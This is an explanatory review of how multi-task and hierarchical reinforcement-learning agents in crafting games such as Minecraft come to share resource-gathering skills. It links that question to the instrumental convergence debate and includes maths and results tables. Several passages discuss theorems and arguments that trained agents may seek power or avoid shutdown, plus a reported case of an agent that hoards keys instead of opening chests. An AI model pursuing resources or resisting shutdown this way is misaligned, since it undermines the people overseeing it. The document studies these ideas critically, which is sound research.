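# Shared gathering skills in goal-conditioned and hierarchical crafting agents

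## What a shared gathering skill is, and what would make it a general habit

Crafting games are video games in which a player collects raw materials, combines them into items and uses those items to reach further materials. Minecraft is the best known. AI researchers use it and similar, smaller games to train agents, which are programs that observe the game and choose what to do next. Most goals in such a game begin with the same few materials, so an agent that practises many goals could learn one way of collecting wood and use it for all of them. That would be a shared gathering skill, meaning one learned way of collecting materials that serves several goals.

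Shared gathering skills are of interest outside games because philosophers and AI safety researchers have argued since at least 2008 that agents with very different aims would tend to acquire the same means, including resources. In a crafting world, researchers can observe a small version of this by counting the resources each agent gathers. An agent with a general habit of acquiring means would gather what its goals need, across many goals and materials, without being told to gather. Tree-chopping that happens to serve several goals is much narrower than such a habit.

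### A small tech tree

In *I Want to Craft Stuff!*, an official Minecraft page for beginners, the new player starts by punching a tree until it drops a log, then turns the log into four planks. Four planks make a crafting table, which gives access to larger recipes. One of these is the wooden pickaxe, which takes three planks and two sticks. The player can use it to mine stone, then use the stone to make a better pickaxe. Researchers call this order of dependence a tech tree.

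*SoMi-ToM* (2025), a benchmark that tests how well AI models understand what agents in Minecraft are doing, gives the remaining quantities: two planks make four sticks, eight planks make a chest, six planks make three doors, and three stone and two sticks make a stone pickaxe. For a player who starts with nothing, adding up the recipes gives an even result.

| Goal | Planks, including four for the table | Logs to collect | Other material |
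|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden pickaxe | 9 | 3 | none |
| Stone pickaxe | 9 | 3 | 3 stone |
| One chest | 12 | 3 | none |
| Three doors | 10 | 3 | none |

The stone pickaxe needs no extra wood because one batch of four sticks is enough for both pickaxes. It is easy to miscalculate how much wood is needed. In an example from *BAR* (2025), which describes a planning agent for Minecraft, the agent tries to make a wooden pickaxe from two logs, ends up with two planks when it needs three, and has to go back for another log.

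When many tasks start with gathering wood, watching an agent chop a tree also reveals little about what the wood is for, or whether the agent has any further purpose for it. *SoMi-ToM* showed videos of crafting agents to models that process both images and text. In one case, a model identified collecting logs as the final goal, although the video ended with an agent crafting a boat.

### Policies, goals and options

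Most of these agents learn at least partly by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from experience to maximise a number called the reward. A policy is the rule that maps what the agent observes, such as the game screen, to its next action, such as a key press or mouse movement. In these systems the policy is usually a neural network. Designers may choose to reward only the finished chest, or every log collected along the way. Rewarding each log trains chopping directly, whether or not the agent needs the wood for a chest.

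A goal-conditioned policy is a single policy that takes a description of the goal as an extra input. STEVE-1, a Minecraft agent that follows short instructions, is an example. The network has no component labelled "get wood", so researchers have to infer from the agent's behavior whether it shares a gathering skill between goals.

The alternative is to divide the work. A sub-policy is a policy for one part of a task, such as getting wood, that an agent can call on in several tasks. Its most common formal version is the option, which has three components in the notation of the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026):

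$$o = (I_o, \pi_o, \beta_o)$$

Here $I_o$ is the set of states in which the option may start, $\pi_o$ is the policy that runs while the option is active, and $\beta_o(s)$ is the probability that it stops in state $s$. An option for getting wood might start wherever a tree is in view, have the agent walk to the trunk and hit it, and stop with probability 1 as soon as the agent has one more log than before.

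In a hierarchical agent, a higher level chooses among sub-policies and a lower level carries them out. For any goal in the table, the higher level would call the wood option three times before doing anything else. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) compares this arrangement to a software library, in that a programmer can call a function without knowing how it works inside, and can combine functions into programs that the functions' writers never planned. A ready-made skill for opening doors saves an agent from learning the movements afresh, but it may fail on a stuck door that needs an unusual push. The paper also distinguishes hierarchies that a human expert defines from hierarchies that an agent has to discover for itself. This difference largely determines how much we can infer about learning from a shared skill.

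### The instrumental convergence thesis

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument about means and ends its best-known form, the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate achievements raise the chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so Bostrom inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His candidates include acquiring resources, self-preservation and cognitive improvement. Logs are a toy example of such a resource because an agent needs three of them whether its goal is a chest, a door or a pickaxe.

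Much of the criticism targets the step from usefulness to pursuit. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits the thesis into Goal Realization, the claim that certain things would help with many goals, and Goal Pursuit, the claim that many agents would pursue those things. For example, money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank to get it. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, draws a similar distinction and stresses that acquiring resources can interfere with a goal. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources, because hoarding would delay the delivery.

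Gallow then considers an ideally rational agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. In a one-off choice between two acts, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either. When the agent has more than two acts to choose from, or makes a series of choices, Gallow finds some biases, including one towards acts that leave more choices for later. Gallow finds no bias towards acquiring resources as such.

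Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the thesis. Tarsney describes a situation by the set of lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes) an agent can bring about from it. If one situation offers every lottery that another does, plus others, an agent with randomly drawn goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, as having an all-purpose resource might allow, the agent chooses the situation with the larger set with probability 1.

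Gallow and Tarsney both find that ideal agents tend to favour keeping their options open, but they disagree about whether acquiring resources amounts to the same thing. Tarsney thinks it can come close, but concedes that this requires a lot of idealisation, because nearly every real choice rules out some others. For example, an agent can't mine while it is gathering wood.

Tarsney also proves a limit on the thesis, which is the main reason for doubt here. Different goals may call for different means, so no ranking that orders every pair of situations by power can reliably predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown. An agent that finds most outcomes acceptable mainly needs protection against a few terrible ones, while an agent that cares about one rare outcome needs whatever leads to it. In Minecraft, the first agent would stock food and armour, and the second would stock iron.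 Goals share more requirements near the root of a tech tree than further along it. In the table above, all four goals take logs and only one takes stone.

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, objects on other grounds. The argument depends on what it means to promote a goal. Sharadin considers two accounts of this and finds that neither supports the conclusion that almost any agent has reason to acquire extreme levels of resources. This objection concerns extreme levels, so it doesn't affect the case for collecting a small amount, such as three logs.

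### From ideal agents to trained networks

These arguments mostly concern agents that choose perfectly, given their goals, as does the best-known theorem in the area. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available. An optimal policy is the best one possible for a given reward, but training produces a policy that earned some reward during practice, and the two may differ widely. Thorstad also worries about the word "most", because a count of how many rearrangements of an agent's values would favour some act is weak evidence about a particular agent, which acts on the values it has.

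*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) identifies two gaps between the theorem and a trained system. The system may never learn to optimise its training reward, and training shapes whatever goals it does learn, so those goals are not a random draw from all possible goals. To close the gaps, Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal, and that this goal is drawn at random from those consistent with its behaviour in training. Under these and several further assumptions, most such goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown in a new situation. One of the further assumptions is that the agent cannot get from the new situation back to any state it visited in training. A Minecraft agent given a new goal among familiar trees is in nearly the opposite position, and the proof concerns shutdown rather than gathering.

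A trained network can depart from the ideal by failing to gather when gathering would plainly help, or by gathering to no purpose. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* explains the second possibility with the example of plane tickets. People buy tickets because they want to go somewhere, and they don't need a separate drive to buy them. An ideal agent would likewise gather logs only because they serve its goal. But the article allows that reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever preceded success, can produce a separate drive, as evolution produced curiosity in humans.

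Something similar happened in a simple game, in an experiment by Langosco and colleagues that Thorstad recounts. An agent learned to open chests with keys, but in levels with plenty of keys, it kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad doubts that a system with much broader training would make this mistake. Many crafting agents, however, have trained in a single game, and in that respect they are more like this agent than like a general language model.

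### Four tests

Four tests help to sort the cases. They are working criteria, with no standing as an established standard in the field.

The reuse test is whether the same learned behaviour serves several goals, including goals absent from training. An agent that fails has learned separate routines that happen to look alike. Good evidence of reuse would be that practice on chests makes the agent quicker at getting wood for doors. Chopping trees under every goal is not enough, since a network could in principle store a separate way of chopping for each goal.

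Passing means little if a designer built in the reuse. For example, if a programmer trains a sub-policy called "get wood" and writes a plan for each item that begins by calling it, the plans guarantee reuse before the agent has learned anything, and that reuse reflects the programmer's knowledge of the tech tree. Passing means more when a single network receives only final goals, and reward only for finished items, because the overlap must then come from training. Whether training on many goals favours such a shared default behaviour is partly a mathematical question.

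To test for unprompted use, the researcher gives the agent only the final goal and watches whether it gathers. An agent that passes has worked out for itself that the goal requires those materials. The agents in *SoMi-ToM* could not pass, because the language model that controls them receives a numbered recipe along with the goal, and for most items the recipe starts with an instruction to collect at least three logs. An agent may also be very good at chopping wood and still fail, because a person or a planning program has to tell it to gather. A policy that imitates recorded human play may chop trees simply because players usually do, so a goal that needs no wood, such as collecting dirt, is a useful comparison. If the agent heads for the trees with that goal too, the goal has little effect on its gathering.

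An agent is sensitive to need if it stops or skips gathering when it already has enough. The recipes make this easy to test. An agent whose goal is one chest, with a crafting table in place, should collect two logs if it holds no planks, one if it holds four, and none if it holds eight. An agent that fails might be following a fixed routine, in which case it would collect its usual number of logs and then make the chest. Or it might have a separate drive to collect, in which case it would stay at the trees and leave the chest unmade, much like the key collector. The test needs a bounded goal, because an agent that must make as many chests as possible has good reason to keep chopping. If a designer wrote the stopping rule into an option, or if a planning program checks the inventory, stopping is not evidence that the learned policy is sensitive to need.

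The hardest test to pass is breadth, which is whether the behaviour extends to materials the agent never trained to collect. Arbital points out that a narrow strategy, such as mining with pickaxes, is much less likely to suit most goals than the general strategy of acquiring resources. The same distinction separates an agent that only cuts wood from one that gathers whatever its goal requires. Suppose an agent has trained on wood and stone and now receives a goal that needs wool. If it ignores nearby sheep, its habit covers only wood and stone. If it walks up to a sheep but fails to get the wool, it has shown some tendency to seek what the goal needs without the skill to obtain it. Both agents would count as failures if we measured only the success rate. An agent that picked up every new material it met, whatever its goal, would pass the test of breadth but fail the test of need, and its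 behaviour would be closer to hoarding than to the means-end reasoning that Bostrom had in mind.

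## When training on many goals favours one shared behaviour

Whether an agent trained on many goals learns one shared way of gathering depends partly on its training objective. KL-regularised multi-task reinforcement learning explicitly favours sharing. Each goal has its own policy, and all the goals share a default policy that does not receive the goal as an input. The objective rewards each goal's policy for its results and penalises it when its actions depart from the default.

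### The objective and the best default

Teh, Bapst and colleagues (2017) proposed this arrangement in *Distral* to address a problem with training a single network on several tasks. Even when the tasks are related, the updates that improve one often interfere with another, and one task can dominate the rest. Teh and colleagues therefore had the tasks share a policy instead of network weights.

Tirumala, Galashov and colleagues (2020), in *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, developed the theory further. With a coefficient $\alpha$ to set the size of the penalty, their objective is

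$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_w p(w)\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_w}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\Big(r_w(s_t,a_t) - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_w(\cdot\mid x_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x_t)\big]\Big)\right]$$

Here $w$ is a goal, $p(w)$ is how often it comes up in training, $\pi_w$ is its policy and $r_w$ its reward. The default is $\pi_0$. The history $x_t$ contains everything the agent has observed and done up to step $t$, and $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later steps count for less. For a single decision, the KL divergence is

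$$\mathrm{KL}[\pi_w\|\pi_0] = \sum_a \pi_w(a\mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi_w(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}$$

It is zero when the two policies give every action the same probability. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

Training can alternate between improving the goal policies and improving the default. For a fixed default, the best policy for each goal is a reweighted version of that default:

$$\pi_w^*(a\mid x) \propto \pi_0(a\mid x)\,\exp\big(Q_w(x,a)/\alpha\big)$$

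where $Q_w(x,a)$ is the return the agent can expect after action $a$, net of later penalties. For fixed goal policies, the default affects the objective only through the penalty. Minimising the penalty then amounts to predicting the agent's next action without any information about the goal except the history. The best prediction is a mixture:

$$\pi_0^*(a\mid x) = \sum_w p(w\mid x)\,\pi_w(a\mid x)$$

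The weight $p(w\mid x)$ is the probability that the goal is $w$ given the history, so a policy gets more weight if it is likely to have produced the agent's behaviour so far. Tirumala and colleagues point out that this default behaves exactly like an agent that picks a goal at random and then follows the policy for it.

The default policy must not receive the goal, because it could then copy every goal's policy, and the penalty would vanish without any sharing. *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* (Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2019) also relates the penalty to mutual information, which measures how much knowing the goal helps to predict the action. With the best possible default, the average penalty equals this mutual information. The objective therefore penalises behaviour that depends on the goal.

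Distral also has a term that rewards randomness in each task's policy. Without it, the default policy and all the task policies can settle on the solution to an easy task before the agent has found any reward in the harder ones. In a crafting game, the easy task would probably be one near the root of the tech tree, such as collecting a single log.

### Two goals that need wood and one that needs grass

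Suppose an agent with an empty inventory can walk either to a tree or to a patch of grass. Its goal is equally likely to be a chest, a set of doors or some grass. The default starts out uniform, and each goal's policy makes the useful choice with probability 0.9. These numbers are only illustrative. At the first step the history is no guide to the goal, so the best default walks to the tree with probability

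$$\frac{0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1}{3} \approx 0.63$$

The penalty for each of the two wood goals is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.63} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.37} \approx 0.19 \text{ nats}$$

and for the grass goal it is

$$0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.63} + 0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.37} \approx 0.62 \text{ nats}$$

The average penalty is about 0.33 nats, which is the mutual information between goal and action. If the third goal were a pickaxe, all three policies and the default would walk to the tree with probability 0.9, and the penalty would be zero.

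The goal policies then adjust to the new default. With a uniform default, the action values gave odds of nine to one in favour of the useful choice. Multiplying those odds by the new default's odds raises the wood policies' probability of walking to the tree to 0.94. It also raises the grass policy's probability from 0.10 to 0.16, although wood is no use for that goal. If the two updates repeat while the values stay the same, the default settles at about 0.71 and the grass policy at about 0.21. The grass policy's probability rises because most of the other goals need wood. A smaller $\alpha$ would weaken this effect.

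From the second step onwards, the default policy's choice depends on the agent's history. With the original policies, if the agent has taken one step towards the tree and faces the same choice again, the chest and door goals are now much more likely than the grass goal. The default's probability of heading for the tree therefore rises from 0.63 to 0.86. After a step towards the grass, it would fall to 0.25. A default policy can thus keep gathering wood once it has started, without any input that names the goal.

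Now suppose the agent starts with a crafting table and eight planks, which is enough for either a chest or three doors. The useful actions are to craft the chest, craft the doors or walk to the grass. If each policy takes its own useful action with probability 0.9 and each of the other two with probability 0.05, the best default is to choose uniformly at random among the three, and the penalty is about 0.70 nats for every goal. Policies can still share behaviour after the agent has gathered its last log. An agent that starts with three logs has to make planks and a table whether its goal is a chest or doors, so those two policies agree for a few steps.

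*Towards an Understanding of Default Policies in Multitask Policy Optimization* (Moskovitz, Arbel and colleagues, 2021) formalises this condition. For a default to speed up learning, the tasks' best policies must agree in at least some states. The paper measures disagreement by total variation distance, which is 0 when two deterministic policies take the same action and 1 when they take different ones. The best default in a given state takes the action that is best for the largest share of tasks. It improves on a uniform default if its average distance from the tasks' best policies is below $1 - 1/|A|$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. With two actions, the threshold is one half. Two wood goals and one grass goal give an average distance of one third, so a default of walking to the tree helps. With one goal of each kind, the distance is one half, so the default is no better than a uniform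 one.

Moskovitz and colleagues tested this on a branching maze in which the rewards moved around within one lower section, so every task required the same turns to reach it. The default policies their agents learned favoured the correct turn at the entrance and were close to uniform where the section began. A default that copied half-trained policies favoured the correct turn less strongly, even at the entrance, and agents earned more reward when the default's training started later within each task.

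Tirumala and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a simulated humanoid to walk to a series of targets. The KL divergence between its policy and the default stayed low while it walked and rose sharply whenever a new target appeared. In a crafting game, the divergence would probably rise in a similar way when the agent has enough wood and starts making the item.

Moskovitz and colleagues call the average of the tasks' best actions a "habit function", after a model of habit in psychology. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) extends the comparison by likening a simple default policy to the human habit system. It reports that agents trained with such a policy learn new tasks from the same domain faster. Such a habit links specific actions to specific situations, such as walking to a tree when the inventory is empty, so it would not by itself pass the test of breadth.

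### When goals conflict

The grass policy in the example became worse because it shared a default with goals that needed different behaviour. *QMP* (Zhang, Jain and colleagues, 2023) argues that Distral and similar methods have this problem, because pulling every policy towards one shared policy biases them all towards average behaviour. This does harm wherever two tasks need different actions in the same state.

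Their alternative is to share behaviour selectively. Each task keeps its own policy, and at every step of practice each policy proposes an action. The agent takes the action with the highest value under the current task's own estimate, and only the current task's policy learns from the result. An agent practising for doors could borrow the chest policy's way of reaching a tree and ignore the grass policy. The borrowing changes only how the agent collects experience, so the training objective stays the same. Zhang and colleagues prove that the method still converges to the best policy for problems with finitely many states and actions.

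Researchers tested one method of sharing behaviour between policies on a robot arm with five tasks. Four of the tasks had some subgoals in common, while the fifth required the arm to stay still. The method passed 90% success after half a million steps, and the next best way of sharing behaviour took three times as many steps to converge. Choosing among the policies at random reached only 60%. On two sets of tasks without direct conflicts, however, a method that pulled all the policies towards their average also did very well. Uniform sharing seems reasonable near the root of a tech tree and riskier further along.

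*Efficient Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Cross-Task Policy Guidance* (2025) notes that, with this kind of selection, the action with the highest value at one step may not belong to a policy that works well over many steps. Zhang and colleagues found that following each chosen policy for several steps helped in some environments, including a maze where the tasks overlapped heavily, but their proof does not cover this multi-step version.

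Selective borrowing also makes the reuse test harder to interpret. Practice on chests could speed up learning to get wood for doors even if training ends with two separate policies for chopping.

Distral's results depended on the tasks. It learned faster and performed better than the alternatives on a set of eight mazes. On eight laser-tag games that differed much more, some of which required jumping, it did not significantly outperform agents trained separately on each game. *Learning Policy Committees for Effective Personalization in MDPs with Diverse Tasks* (Ge, Lanier and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case in which five tasks require speeds of 10, 12, 20, 22 and 100. A single policy trained on all five would do badly, and even with two policies, the task requiring a speed of 100 would disrupt training for the others. Ge and colleagues instead train a small committee of policies,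 one for each cluster of similar tasks, and accept that a few unusual tasks may have no good policy. In a crafting game, that might mean one policy for tasks that start with wood and another for tasks that start with grass.

Interference and reuse can also occur in the same system. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) describes a robot policy, trained on several tasks, that sometimes tried to pick up a different object with the high grasp meant for a credit card. After training in simulation to choose among its behaviours, the robot used suitable ones more reliably and applied some useful strategies from one task to another.

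### Training without a penalty

Most goal-conditioned networks train without any explicit term for a shared default. *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling* (2026) gives the standard objective for $k$ tasks:

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} J_i(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights and $J_i$ is the expected return on task $i$. A network that chops in the same way for chests and doors scores no higher than one with two equally good ways of chopping. Using one set of weights for every goal may still lead to overlap, but the objective doesn't require it. Joint training can also hurt as well as help, as it did for MineDojo's agent on twelve Minecraft tasks. Some guarantees for multi-task learning don't concern shared behaviour. In *Provable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, the tasks share a compact representation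 of their rewards.

A network may also converge on one behaviour because its actions hardly depend on the goal. This can happen with hindsight relabelling, in which researchers take a recording, pick a state that occurs later in it and treat that state as the goal. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, compare the resulting policy $\pi^*$ with $\beta$, the average recorded behaviour when the goal is unknown. They prove that

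$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi^*,\beta)^2\big] \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[\Delta_Q^2]}{8\alpha^2} + I(A;G\mid S)$$

where $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is total variation distance, $\Delta_Q$ is the gap in value between the best and worst available actions, and $I(A;G\mid S)$ is the mutual information between action and goal in a given state. As goals become more distant, the value gap shrinks, because one action makes less difference to the final result. The mutual information cannot grow, and it falls when different routes lead to the same outcome. Three objects, for instance, can go into place in six different orders and end up in the same arrangement. Similarly, a finished chest is little guide to which tree the player visited first. Behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict recorded actions, has only the mutual information to keep it away from the average.

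Zhou and colleagues separated this effect from the difficulty of distant goals by using a planner that gave each policy only nearby goals during testing. Cloned policies still did much worse if they had trained on distant goals, while the drop was smaller for policies trained by reinforcement learning. This effect is one reason a network cloned from human play in Minecraft might chop trees whatever its goal.

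Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) report a related failure in robots. *ReSteer* tested three robot models that each completed over 90% of their tasks under a fixed instruction. When the instruction changed partway through a task, their average success fell to between 25% and 40%. Chen and colleagues attribute this drop to training data in which each recording follows one instruction from start to finish, so the robot's situation usually reveals the task and the instruction adds little. A crafting agent trained on such recordings might likewise keep chopping trees after its goal changed to one that needs no wood.

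### Goals outside the training set

A default reflects the goals that researchers chose for training. If the example had two grass goals and one wood goal, the same formula would give a default that walks to the tree with probability 0.37. Tirumala and colleagues found a similar dependence when a four-legged walker had to push a box to one place and then go to another. The walker learned fastest with a default that received the box's position and had learned to push it. They note that if touching the box reduced the reward, a default that headed for the target locations might work better.

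Recent work on options makes similar assumptions. Klissarov and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Ivanov and others for finding options that minimise average planning time across a distribution of tasks. An option that ends with three logs in the inventory could shorten planning for all the wood goals, but would be useless to an agent whose goals involved only grass. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looks for options that explain as much as possible of an agent's behaviour on a few source tasks, which are ideally representative of the domain. The formal guarantees in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) have a similar limit. They cover a policy's performance on unseen tasks, provided that these come from the same distribution as the sampled ones.

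A fixed default can discourage an agent from gathering an unfamiliar material. Suppose a default trained on wood goals approaches a sheep with probability 0.01, and a new goal requires wool. A policy that approaches the sheep with probability 0.9 would receive a penalty of about 3.8 nats, roughly six times the penalty for the grass goal. The penalty would fall if the default kept learning with wool among its goals, but some systems keep it fixed. OpenAI did this when it fine-tuned VPT, a Minecraft agent that had first learned from human play.

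## Small crafting worlds: named sub-skills and single goal-conditioned networks

Three early studies looked for shared skills in worlds small enough that researchers knew exactly which items depended on which. Policy sketches (2017) split each task into named steps and gave each name its own network. Unicorn (2018) used one network for a chain of goals, each depending on the one before. In a 2022 study of successor features, agents learned to collect several materials before they had anything to craft. All three studies used few goals by today's standards.

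### Policy sketches

*Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches* (Andreas, Klein and Levine, 2017) introduced a two-dimensional crafting game inspired by Minecraft. The agent picks up wood, grass and iron, and turns them into items at a workbench, a toolshed or a factory. The game has ten tasks, such as making a plank or getting a gem, and the agent receives a reward only when it completes one. An agent that starts out acting at random almost never completes the longest tasks, so it gets too little reward to learn them.

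Each task therefore comes with a sketch, a short list of named steps. The sketch for a plank is "get wood, use toolshed", and for a stick it is "get wood, use workbench". These names are arbitrary symbols to the agent. Nothing connects "get wood" with trees, and collecting wood earns no reward. The only information the names provide is that the same name stands for the same behaviour in every task.

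Each name has its own small neural network. At every step, the active network chooses either a game action or STOP, which passes control to the network for the next name in the sketch. These networks are sub-policies that work like options, except that they can start anywhere and have to learn when to stop.

The parameters are tied, so every task with "get wood" in its sketch uses the same weights for that step, and training on planks changes how the agent starts making a stick. Tying also gives the name "get wood" its meaning. If the agent only ever made planks, its two networks could split the task at any point, and the "get wood" network might carry the wood all the way to the toolshed. But sticks need the workbench, so a "get wood" network that always went to the toolshed would waste time on that task.

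Training makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than expected. The expectation comes from a critic, a second model that predicts future reward from the current state. For sub-policy $b$ in task $\tau$, the change in the weights is

$$\Delta\theta_b \propto \sum_i \nabla\log\pi_b(a_i\mid s_i)\,\big(q_i - c_\tau(s_i)\big)$$

where $q_i$ is the discounted reward that followed action $a_i$, and $c_\tau$ is the critic. The tasks share sub-policies, but each task has its own critic, because the same action can be worth different amounts in different tasks. Suppose that picking up wood leads to a plank 10 steps later in one task and to a gem 40 steps later in another. With a discount of 0.9 per step, the wood is worth about 0.35 in the plank task and 0.015 in the gem task. A shared critic might predict the average, about 0.18. Picking up wood for a gem would then look like a mistake,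 although it was the right thing to do. Such errors cancel out over many attempts, but they make each update much noisier. Slides by Andreas and colleagues give an average reward of 0.40 with one critic per sub-policy and 0.89 with one per task.

The last component is a curriculum, which is a rule for choosing what the agent practises. Training starts with tasks limited to two steps, which are making planks, sticks, cloth and rope. When the lowest average reward on any of these tasks passes 0.8, the limit rises to three steps, which adds making a bridge. The limit keeps rising until it reaches five steps, which adds getting the gem. Within the current limit, the agent practises most on the tasks where it is furthest from the maximum reward. By the time it tries to make a bridge, it can already get wood and use the factory, so getting iron is the only new step.

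The appendix to *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches* lists every sketch. "Get wood" appears in eight of the ten (all but those for cloth and rope), "get iron" in five and "get grass" in three. Every sketch begins with one of these gathering steps.

### Completion rates

Andreas and colleagues compared their modular agent with independent policies that learn each task separately, a joint network that learns all the tasks and receives the whole sketch as an extra input, and option-critic, which discovers its own options without sketches. The modular agent also did much better than a fourth alternative, a single network that estimates the value of each action from the game state and the name of the current step.

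To test generalisation, the researchers held out two four-step tasks, making a bed and making an axe, and trained the agents on the other eight. In the zero-shot test, the agent received the sketch for a held-out task and had to complete the task without further practice. In the adaptation test, it received no sketch and had to learn the task through practice. The modular agent did this by trying its existing sub-policies in different orders. The table gives the share of tasks each agent completed after training.

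| Agent | All ten tasks | Held-out tasks, with sketch | Held-out tasks, no sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Joint network | 0.49 | 0.01 | not applicable |
| Independent policies | 0.44 | not applicable | 0.01 |
| Option-critic | 0.47 | not applicable | 0.42 |

The modular agent passes the reuse test, since its "get wood" network worked in tasks it had not trained on. But the researchers arranged this reuse by writing the same name into eight sketches, and the agent itself learned only the behaviour that the name refers to. The axe is also an easier test than it looks, because its sketch is identical to the first four steps of the gem sketch, so an agent that had learned to get gems would already have been making axes. The bed is a harder test, since no training sketch goes from the toolshed to collecting grass.

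The adaptation result is the closest the study comes to unprompted gathering. Nobody told the agent to start with wood, and its eight named behaviours allow 4,096 possible sequences of four, yet it did almost as well as it did with the sketch. It had a large advantage, however, because three of the eight ready-made behaviours were ways of gathering. It also found the right order by trial and error on the new task, so the result is no evidence that it could have inferred from the goal alone that a bed needs wood.

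The experiments don't test whether the agent gathers a material only when it needs it. A fixed sketch calls "get wood" even if the agent is already carrying some, although the network could in principle stop at once. The experiments also don't test whether the agent can gather new materials, since an agent with sub-policies for wood, grass and iron has no sub-policy for a fourth.

### Why the joint network's failure matters

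The joint network trained on the same sketches as the modular agent, with the same curriculum. Six of the eight training sketches contained "get wood", yet the network almost always failed on new sketches that contained it. Andreas and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the training sketches. Training on many tasks that included "get wood" did not by itself give the network a reusable skill.

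Many of the tasks shared a first step that was specified in the input, but the joint network could still reach a completion rate of 0.49 on the full set of tasks without learning a version of "get wood" that worked in a new combination. Other goal-conditioned agents may also complete tasks without learning sub-skills they can reuse.

The failure may have other causes, though. The joint network had to infer which step of the sketch it had reached, whereas the modular agent tracks this using the STOP action. The joint network had also learned only about half of its training tasks, perhaps because of interference between them. And eight sketches are very few for learning how sketches work in general. A network trained on thousands might do much better, so the result doesn't rule out shared skills in a single network.

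Option-critic did no better than the joint network on the full set of tasks, but it scored 0.42 in the adaptation test, far above the 0.01 for independent policies. Some of what it had learned without named subtasks was evidently useful for beds and axes. Later methods in Craftax and Minecraft also look for subtasks without being given their names.

### Unicorn

*Unicorn* (Mankowitz, Žídek and colleagues, 2018) trained a single goal-conditioned network with no named parts. The network estimates $Q(s,a;g)$, the future reward that an agent in state $s$ can expect after action $a$ if its goal is $g$. Most of the network processes the screen image and a list of the last five objects collected. The goal enters only in the final layers, so the earlier layers produce the same description of the situation for every goal.

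The agent moves around a three-dimensional room and picks up objects by walking into them. In the main experiment, it has to collect a key, a lock, a door and a chest in that order, and picking up any object out of order breaks the chain. There is no crafting, but the chain works like a tech tree with a single branch. Each object is also a goal with its own reward, and the agent is given one of these goals at random for the whole episode.

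Training is off-policy, which means that the network can learn about one goal from an agent that was pursuing another. For every recorded sequence of steps, the training program works out what reward the agent would have received under each of the goals. The network then learns from all of them at once by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i\sum_t\big(G_{t,i} - Q(s_t,a_t;g_i)\big)^2$$

Here $G_{t,i}$ is the return from step $t$ if the goal had been $g_i$. An agent looking for a key may take an action that an agent looking for a lock would not, and what happens afterward is poor evidence about how to get locks. The calculation therefore stops at that point and uses the network's estimate of the remaining reward.

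At first, the agent almost never reaches a chest. But a quarter of its episodes have the key as their goal, and it learns that goal quickly. After picking up a key, it walks into a lock by accident about four times per episode. This earns no reward under the key goal, but the network can learn from the same recording how to earn one under the lock goal. Once the agent can collect locks on purpose, it starts to run into doors, and later into chests.

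Mankowitz and colleagues compared Unicorn with an expert with the same network but trained only on the chest goal. After 1.5 billion frames, Unicorn collected an average of 4.75 chests per episode when its goal was the chest. The expert averaged 0.05, which is no better than acting at random. The team also trained a "glutton", which received a reward for every object it collected in the right order.

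| Agent | Keys | Locks | Doors | Chests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicorn with the chest goal | 9.93 | 6.99 | 5.92 | 4.75 |
| Glutton | 38.72 | 16.64 | 6.05 | 1.05 |

Unicorn collected about two keys per chest, while the glutton collected about 37 keys per chest. After collecting a door, the glutton was as likely to go for another key as for the chest, because both earned the same reward. Unicorn's gathering depended on its goal. When its goal was the door, it typically collected 10 doors and one chest.

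This passes the test of unprompted use, because the chest goal doesn't mention keys and the agent collected them anyway. However, the researchers had made every prerequisite a training goal with its own reward, and the expert's score shows how much this mattered. The evidence on sensitivity to need is weaker. Unicorn didn't stockpile keys, but it had little reason to, because the chain breaks if the agent picks up a key after a lock. In Minecraft, by contrast, collecting too many logs only wastes some time.

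It is also unclear how much the goals shared behaviour rather than just experience, since the network could still have a separate way of finding keys for each goal. Results from a longer chain, with a cake after the chest, suggest that sharing was incomplete. Unicorn collected a lot of cake when its goal was the chest but failed when its goal was the cake, so the network had learned the necessary behaviour but did not use it when pursuing the cake.

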